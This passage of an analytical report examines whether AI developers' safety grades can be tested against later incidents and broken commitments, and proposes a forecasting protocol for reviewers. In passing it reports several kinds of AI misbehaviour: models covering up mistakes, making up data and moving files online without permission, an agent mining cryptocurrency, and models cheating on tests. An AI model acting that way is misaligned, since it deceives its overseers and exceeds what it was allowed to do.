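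| C | 6 | 15 million | 0.4 | 1.5 million | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 million | 1.0 | 1 million | 3 |

The developer graded B has had four times as many incidents as the one graded D, but a fifth as many per agent hour. Hours with internet access may be a better measure of exposure, however, because an agent without access can hardly break into anyone else's systems. Per hour with access, the B developer has had more incidents than the D developer.

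If the B developer discloses 80% of its incidents, the C developer 40% and the D developer 10%, the true numbers of incidents are 15, 15 and 30. The rates per million hours with internet access are then 7.5, 10 and 30, so the D developer is again the worst. Outsiders who saw only the disclosed incidents and the agents' total hours would rank the developers correctly, but partly by luck.

Nobody outside the companies has the figures for such a table. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that how people use models after release is among the subjects developers disclose least about. News coverage doesn't supply the figures either, because, as *Profitable Panic* points out, AI systems that work without incident go unreported.

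### How much companies disclose

The disclosed incidents are probably a tiny fraction of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), most of the results were not public, and the incidents were not known to have caused tangible harm. Many happened in internal tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so "tens of thousands" is not a count of accidents.

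With numbers this large, a small change in disclosure policy can affect the public count more than any difference in safety does. If a company investigates 10,000 episodes and publishes one in 1,000, outsiders will count ten. They will count 50 if it publishes one in 200, even though its agents behaved the same way.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes such a change of policy. In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases at once and began a new process for staff to report safety issues. Its models had covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet without permission. Nine days later it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in ways it hadn't anticipated, though it didn't consider any of this a breach. A company without such a process might not know that it had comparable cases.

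Some incidents become public whether or not the developer wants them to. Outside researchers found DeepSeek's open database, and DeepSeek never replied to them. Court filings revealed the allegations about Meta's chatbots, and hackers who stole source code from Mistral threatened to leak it. Alibaba Cloud itself disclosed its agent's cryptocurrency mining in a research paper, after a firewall had detected the activity. Companies that American families can easily sue and American journalists watch closely probably have more of their failures exposed.

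The index also rewards disclosure. One of its indicators covers how companies report serious incidents to governments and one another. A company that publishes more of its failures should therefore get a slightly better grade and a longer list of incidents, even if it is exactly as safe as the others. This alone could make better grades correlate with more known incidents.

Giving every developer's models the same tests avoids most of these difficulties. In December 2026 results from Gray Swan's tracker, reported by iAfrica, OpenAI's models cheated to score well 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's models. In four of the six possible pairings of these developers, the models from the developer with the better July grade cheated less. Models from Z.ai, which had a D-, were also among the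 worst.

This is mildly encouraging for the index, but two random rankings would agree on three of the six pairs on average. The index also uses safety benchmarks as evidence, so we should expect some agreement with later benchmarks, and that agreement wouldn't show that developers with better grades do less harm.

### What incident databases can add

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls them severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons to stay silent. The total rose by about 55% each year. A developer with a constant share of these incidents would therefore appear more dangerous each year, so any test of grades has to compare developers over the same period.

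The main databases also depend on voluntary reports and define incidents differently, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025). Grok's sexual images could count as one incident, 23,000 or 3 million. The difference doesn't matter for a yes-or-no test, but it could determine how developers rank by number of incidents.

The developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*. OpenAI and Meta have the highest attributed shares, at 14% and 10%, but Meta would overtake OpenAI if another 5% of all incidents were traced to it and no more were traced to OpenAI. Exposure also affects the counts, since OpenAI's incidents rose dramatically in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

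It isn't always clear who is responsible for a failure, even when the model is known. Mistral publishes its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so customers can run and modify them. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objects that the index penalises this approach. If a customer removes a model's safeguards and then causes harm, the harm might be recorded under Mistral in one database and under the customer in another. Mistral has a point about attribution, but it chose to publish the weights and can't easily withdraw them if something goes wrong.

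Severity ratings could help separate trivial incidents from serious ones, but they need checking too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to classify incidents because there are too many for people to review. The models sometimes invent details, and their ratings can cluster in a narrow part of the scale, so a disaster might be rated only one category above a nuisance.

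Compulsory reporting should eventually produce better data. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. This is much faster than the 84 days in the Australian case. Signatories must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports go to the authorities, so researchers will need access to them to compare grades with incidents.

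### Have developers kept their commitments?

Whether a company keeps its promises is easier to check than how many incidents it has had, and arguably closer to what safety grades are meant to judge. xAI fairly clearly broke a promise when it released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised in its framework. That framework also scored low (16%), which fits the idea that weak frameworks go with broken promises.

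But companies with better frameworks have weakened them too. The institute's July report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic removed its pledge in its February 2026 policy, although SaferAI had given the previous version its highest score (34%).

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two other frameworks. In August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI roughly doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, but its new framework only mentions a substantial acceleration. The new framework also allows the company to justify releasing a model because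 the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.

All five leading American developers weakened some part of their frameworks, whose scores ranged from 16% to 34%. We can't tell from these cases whether higher-scoring frameworks are more likely to last, because we would also need companies whose frameworks held up. Someone could look for such companies among the seven smaller or less advanced developers that SaferAI scored, by checking later versions of their frameworks line by line. But any that kept their commitments may have done so only because those commitments have not yet been hard to keep.

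Counting broken commitments also favors companies that made few of them. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published safety framework to weaken. A company that keeps its single vague promise has a better record than one that drops two of its 20 commitments, though the second company still has 18 in place. SaferAI gives higher scores for firm and specific commitments, which are the ones outsiders can catch a company breaking. A high framework score might therefore go with more visible retreats, even if the company takes safety more seriously.

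How a company abandons a commitment also matters. xAI broke a promise that was still in force when it released Grok 4, whereas Anthropic changed its policy and published lengthy reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for xAI's and Google DeepMind's changes. Revising a pledge openly is better than revising it quietly or breaking it, but a pledge doesn't constrain a company much if the company can revise it whenever it becomes inconvenient. If only breaches counted as failures, a developer could keep a perfect record by deleting each promise shortly before it applied.

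Durability isn't decisive in the index's grades either. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- between December and July, although the company dropped its pause commitment during that time. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. The panel also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited its provisions for outside review, so the higher grade may be a fair judgement of the whole document. But a B- doesn't mean that the company's commitments are likely to last.

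A company that weakens a pledge won't necessarily behave worse. OpenAI was among the companies that had weakened their pledges to pause, yet *Profitable Panic* reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after the agent incidents, though it kept its commercial products running. A grade based only on the policy's text would have counted this case as a failure, even though OpenAI's conduct was at least a partial success.

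Longterm Wiki's *Lab Behavior & Industry* mentions an August 2025 study of 16 companies that found an average compliance rate of 53% with voluntary commitments. Researchers might be able to run a systematic test by repeating such a study with the same criteria and checking whether companies with better grades went on to keep a larger share of their promises. That share would be a better outcome to test than the number of promises a company broke.

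### Grading companies on past incidents

The Summer 2026 edition of the index added an indicator for major safety incidents. This is sensible for a report on how companies behave, but it makes the index harder to test, because grades now partly depend on the kind of event they might be used to predict.

Suppose ten out of 40 developers had a serious incident last year. Five of those ten have another this year, and three of the other 30 have one. A panel that gave a D to every developer with an incident last year and a B to everyone else would get an AUC of 0.73, almost as high as the invented Oslo panel's 0.74, without looking at any safety practices. A real panel would have to predict incidents better than this rule to show that its judgement adds anything.

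Using the earlier edition, which predates the indicator, wouldn't avoid the circularity, because reviewers were already taking incidents into account. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that scores for Current Harms had fallen considerably by December 2025, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT.

Leaving out the whole Current Harms domain would remove much of it and change some rankings. In July, xAI scored 0.65 overall and had an F in that domain, while Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, each with a C-. Multiplying a developer's overall score by six and subtracting the range of scores covered by its Current Harms grade gives the total for the other five domains. Across those five, xAI would average between 0.64 and 0.78, Z.ai between 0.66 and 0.72, and Alibaba Cloud between 0.65 and 0.70. The three would be practically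 tied, so xAI's lower overall grade comes almost entirely from a domain in which the reviewers criticised the sexual images that Grok had already produced.

Some circularity would remain even then. Under Governance & Accountability, reviewers consider past incidents when they judge whether employees can safely raise concerns. Under Information Sharing, they consider a company's record of reporting serious incidents. The new indicator also covers how a company responded to an incident, and reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud for handling its agent's behaviour properly. So the same incident can lower a company's grade in one part of the index and, if the company responds well, raise it in another.

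## How could AI ratings be made testable?

Readers use safety grades both as judgements of how companies behave and as warnings about what might go wrong. The Future of Life Institute could separate the two by asking its reviewers for forecasts as well as grades. It could try this in a single edition, for example one published in July 2027, without changing what the grades mean.

### A protocol for one edition

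1. Reviewers grade every developer as they do now, before they see any forecasting questions.
2. The institute publishes the exact wording of five questions, the sources that count as evidence, and the names of three judges with no ties to the developers, the reviewers or the institute.
3. Each reviewer, working alone, gives a probability for each of the five events at each of the nine developers between 1 August 2027 and 31 July 2028.
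4. An outside archive stores every reviewer's grades and probabilities. The institute publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed a number.
5. The judges count how often each event happened in the previous 12 months under the same definitions. That frequency, adjusted for any clear trend, becomes the base-rate forecast.
6. The judges settle the questions on 31 January 2029, and the institute publishes each reviewer's Brier score beside that of the base-rate forecast.

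The six-month wait before the judges decide leaves time for late disclosures. OpenAI, for example, took 84 days to notify the Australian government. Reviewers now grade only the domains they know best, but every reviewer should answer all 45 questions. Otherwise, someone who skipped the hard questions would look more accurate than someone who tried them.

Reviewers may criticise companies more freely if their own grades stay confidential, so the archive could replace reviewers' names with codes such as "Reviewer 4". Readers might still identify reviewers on a panel of seven, so it may be better to release each reviewer's numbers only after the judges have settled the questions. The institute could immediately publish figures for agreement between reviewers.

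### Two sample questions

| | Kept commitment | Reportable incident |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the developer publish dangerous-capability test results for every flagship model it releases between 1 August 2027 and 31 July 2028, as its safety framework promises? | Between 1 August 2027 and 31 July 2028, will an AI agent operated by the developer gain access, without the owner's permission, to another organisation's computer system? |
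| Yes | Within seven days of each release, a public document gives results for every risk the framework names. | The agent reads, copies or changes something that was not open to the public. Accidents during tests count. |
| No | A flagship model has no such document after seven days, or the developer drops or weakens the promise during the year. | The judges find no such case by their deadline. |
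| Left out | Developers whose framework did not contain the promise on 1 July 2027, and those that kept the promise in place but released no flagship model | Break-ins that the system's owner agreed to, and copies of a model that someone else runs |
| Evidence | The developer's website and copies of it in a public web archive | Statements by the developer, the affected organisation, a court or a public authority, or reports by two news organisations with separate sources |
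| Judges' deadline | 31 January 2029 | 31 January 2029 |

A flagship model here is one that the developer describes at release as its most capable. Dropping the promise counts as "no", so a developer can't void the question by deleting the promise.

Official reports may be confidential, and not every developer has to file them, so the incident question isn't about whether one was filed. It excludes copies of a model that other people run, which partly answers Mistral's objection to the index. The question still depends on disclosure, so reviewers are forecasting whether an incident will both happen and become known.

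### One reviewer's score sheet

The table shows one reviewer's forecasts for four invented developers. The base rates are 80% for keeping the commitment and 20% for an incident.

| Developer and merit grade | Event | Reviewer's forecast | Outcome | Reviewer's squared error | Base-rate forecast's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, B | Keeps commitment | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Birch, C+ | Keeps commitment | 90% | No | 0.81 | 0.64 |
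| Cedar, D | Keeps commitment | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Elm, F | Keeps commitment | None, as Elm made no promise | Not scored | | |
| Alder, B | Incident | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Birch, C+ | Incident | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Cedar, D | Incident | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Elm, F | Incident | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The reviewer gave Alder the best grade and also the highest chance of an incident. These are consistent if Alder runs far more agents than the others. A reader who saw only the grade might have counted Alder's incident as the reviewer's mistake.

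On incidents, the reviewer's average error is 0.125, compared with 0.19 for the base rate, which gives a skill score of 34%. On commitments, the reviewer's average error is 0.33, compared with 0.24 for the base rate, which gives a skill score of -36%. The errors over all seven forecasts add up to 1.48 for both, so a reader who saw only the overall score would conclude that the reviewer knew nothing beyond the base rate.

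A single outcome can also change these scores a lot. If Alder had avoided its incident, the reviewer's skill on incidents would have been -88% instead of 34%. One edition could show whether the procedure works and how closely reviewers agree, but judging the reviewers' accuracy would take several.

### Legal reports as evidence

Reports that companies must file by law could eventually provide better data on outcomes than news coverage does. The Future of Life Institute lists three American state laws that were in force or due to take effect when it prepared its July 2026 edition: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's code of practice also requires incident reports.

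As signed in September 2025, SB 53 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but exempts those reports from the state's public records law. The office is to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. The law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may leave out many break-ins by AI agents.

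A summary that names no companies could show how many incidents are missing from public sources, though not whether Alder had one. If the summary counted 20 incidents and judges using the same definition had found eight in public sources, outsiders would know that those sources covered about 40% of the incidents.

The institute could use its own survey to ask developers how many serious incidents they had reported to authorities in the past 12 months, and whether the judges could read those reports in confidence. Some developers would refuse, but readers would at least know which ones.

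Audits might be more useful for the commitment question, since an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. The institute already recommends that Google DeepMind and Meta arrange audits. An audit would help only if the auditor published a finding on each commitment. An auditor paid by the company also has much the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency. Before relying on a legal report or audit, the institute should confirm that the duty applies to the developer and that the judges will be able to see the result.

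### Invented companies as a common yardstick

Reviewers may mean different things by a C. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they compare answers from different countries. To address this, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. These are short descriptions of invented people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves.

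In a 2002 survey, researchers asked 981 people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexicans reported less say than the Chinese, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. The respondents also rated how much say five invented people had, including Moses, who lacks clean water, can't vote and suffers in silence. Of the Chinese respondents, 40% rated their own say below Moses's. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with that person's ratings of the five invented people, the Mexicans ranked above the Chinese.

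The institute could add files on two invented developers, one weak and one fairly strong. Suppose one reviewer gives the weak developer a D, the strong one a B and Alder a C+. A second reviewer gives the weak developer a C+, the strong one an A- and Alder a C+. Both give Alder the same grade, but the first rates it clearly above the weak developer and the second rates it no higher.

This correction assumes that reviewers judge real and invented companies by the same standards and all understand the descriptions in the same way. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, tested both assumptions with health surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries. For eyesight and mobility, where they could compare self-ratings with more objective measures, respondents in most countries applied fairly consistent standards.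 But different groups understood the descriptions differently in all eight sets. Depending on the set, only 44% to 70% of people put the invented patients in the expected order.

One of their examples is an annual visit to the doctor, which might suggest good preventive care in a rich country and poor health in a poor one. AI reviewers could disagree in the same way about an invented developer that disclosed 12 incidents, with some taking the disclosures as a sign of candour and others as a sign of danger. Concrete descriptions should reduce such disagreement, and seven specialists probably have more in common than the populations of ten countries. Even so, the institute should ask reviewers to explain their grades for the invented companies before using those grades to adjust any others.

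### Estimating each reviewer's standards

V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy, corrects for different standards with a statistical model. About five experts rate each country in each year on questions such as how free its citizens are from political killings, on a scale from 0 to 4. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how it works:

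perceived level = true level + the expert's error

Each expert has their own thresholds between categories and chooses the category that contains the level they perceive. The model jointly estimates the true levels, the thresholds and the typical size of each expert's errors.

Suppose a developer's true level is 0.5 and two reviewers estimate it with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The lenient reviewer gives at least a C when their estimate is above 0, and the strict reviewer does so only when it is above 1. The lenient reviewer will then give at least a C 84% of the time and the strict one 16%, although they see the company in the same way. If the strict reviewer also graded other companies harshly, the model would adjust for that strictness.

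Marquardt and Pemstein warn that a simple average of expert ratings may be inaccurate when experts differ in skill and how they interpret the scale. According to Pemstein and colleagues, V-Dem's model for combining ratings tends to do about as well as other methods or better under a range of assumptions. The model also produces uncertainty intervals, and when two intervals don't overlap, V-Dem is confident that the difference is not measurement error. A similar rule would stop readers from treating OpenAI's fall of 0.03 on the AI Safety Index as a real decline.

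The model's main weakness is that nobody observes the true level, so it has to estimate an expert's reliability largely from how well the expert's ratings fit with everyone else's. If six reviewers missed a danger that a seventh saw, the model would probably give the seventh too little weight.

The index also has too few grades for the full model. Its scale has 13 letters from A+ to F, so the model would have to estimate 12 thresholds and an error size for each reviewer, who gives at most nine grades in a domain. Reducing the scale to A, B, C, D and F would cut the unknowns to five per reviewer, and combining the six domains would provide up to 54 grades from each. However, reviewers who grade all nine companies are much easier to compare than V-Dem's experts, most of whom rate only one country.

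Adding earlier editions would provide more data but could hide sudden changes. When V-Dem's researchers tried linking each year's level to the previous year's, Germany's good scores after the Second World War pulled up its scores for the Holocaust years. The same smoothing could inflate the rating of an AI developer that abruptly abandoned its safety practices.

### Weighting reviewers by known answers

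Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts against facts instead of against one another. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a range as well as a best estimate. Their scores on the calibration questions determine how much weight their other answers get.

One part of the score, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible an expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. For example, if each range really had a 90% chance of containing the answer, seven of ten answers would fall outside their ranges only about nine times in a million. The other part rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well with ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is based on the product of the two parts, and experts whose statistical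 accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions each. They weighted experts by their performance on about 80% of the calibration questions and tested the weights on the rest. On a measure that combines accuracy and narrowness, the weighted answers beat a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that performance weights improved predictions by 58%, compared with 29% for equal weights.

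The overall evidence for weighting is more mixed. In the 33 studies, the weighted answers were about twice as informative as the plain average but had lower statistical accuracy on new questions. In an early check by Robert Clemen, weighting beat the plain average in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting in one analysis but not in a larger one. Colson and Cooke reply that such checks, which leave out one question at a time, are biased against weighting. They may be right, but Cooke invented the method, so independent tests would be more convincing.

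A calibration question for the index might be "What percentage of the security flaws reported to Alder last year did it fix within 30 days?", if Alder had privately given the institute the figure. Writing ten or more good questions like this would take a lot of work, and Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. A reviewer who knows how quickly companies fix flaws may also be no better than others at predicting which companies will break promises.

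The protocol could test this. Cooke's method usually has to be checked on calibration questions because the quantities of interest rarely become known. Here, the outcomes of the forecast events would be known by January 2029. Until then, the institute should use the plain average for its main result and publish the weighted average alongside it.

### Do these probabilities have any basis?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are little more than guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and the record of smaller ones. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar past events or reliable theory to use.

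A good record on other questions is little evidence that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are accurate, because exaggerating those estimates barely changes ordinary scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster reliably with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

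However, comparing overall scores is a slow way to find this fault. It is faster to check how often the events given 1% happened, which should reveal the fault after about 3,000 such forecasts, or 300,000 in total. But no record of AI forecasts will be nearly that long soon, so their practical conclusion holds.

The argument is much weaker against the two sample questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, where a forecaster's past success is some evidence of future skill. Developers have broken or weakened several commitments since 2025, and agents have broken into other organisations' systems more than once. These sets of similar events are small and imperfect, especially because newer models may fail in new ways, but they are a much better basis for forecasts than anything available for extinction.

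Reviewers who predicted these events well would still not have shown that they can predict extinction, so the protocol should give the Existential Safety domain only a merit grade.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that making a question precise can remove what made it important. They agree with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines will match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defines this by exam results. The commitment question has a milder version of this problem, because it can show that a developer published its test results but not that the tests were good.

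### When a warning works

Suppose a reviewer gives Alder a 40% chance of an incident. Alder reads this, restricts its agents' internet access and cuts the risk to 10%. If no incident follows, the reviewer's squared error is 0.16, which is worse than the 0.01 for a forecast of 10%, even though the reviewer's warning led Alder to reduce the risk.

Keeping the probabilities sealed until the judges decide would prevent this. The published grades could still change Alder's behaviour, so a reviewer who expects Alder to react to a bad grade should account for that reaction when estimating the probability of an incident. A reviewer who knows of an urgent danger should still tell the developer at once, and the archive should record the warning.

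Sealed forecasts can't show whether the index makes companies safer, but a small experiment might. The institute could write ten specific, non-urgent recommendations for each of the nine developers, send a randomly chosen half and withhold the rest for a year. If developers carried out 18 of the 45 recommendations they received and seven of the 45 withheld, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. That would be good evidence that the recommendations changed behaviour, but not that the changes prevented any incidents.

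### Improving only what reviewers grade

Developers can also respond to grades by improving their paperwork. A company can improve its record on one indicator just by answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A grade for the policy alone would not have reflected this.

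Asking about events makes this kind of improvement less rewarding, because a better policy document doesn't prevent a break-in. But developers can manipulate events too, by keeping incidents secret or replacing firm promises with vague ones. Evidence from affected organisations and courts would limit secrecy, and counting weakened promises as broken would discourage companies from weakening them. Neither would stop a new company from promising very little from the start.

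The institute could also keep secret which questions it will use. In the second step of the protocol, it might publish a list of 20 possible events, with the wording and evidence rules for each. It would draw five by lot after grading, and the reviewers would have to keep the draw confidential until the judges had settled those five. A developer that wanted to look good would have to improve on all 20, which is closer to what the grades are supposed to encourage. If its grades rose over several editions while its results on the drawn questions stayed the same, the institute would have reason to suspect that the developer was improving only what reviewers could see.
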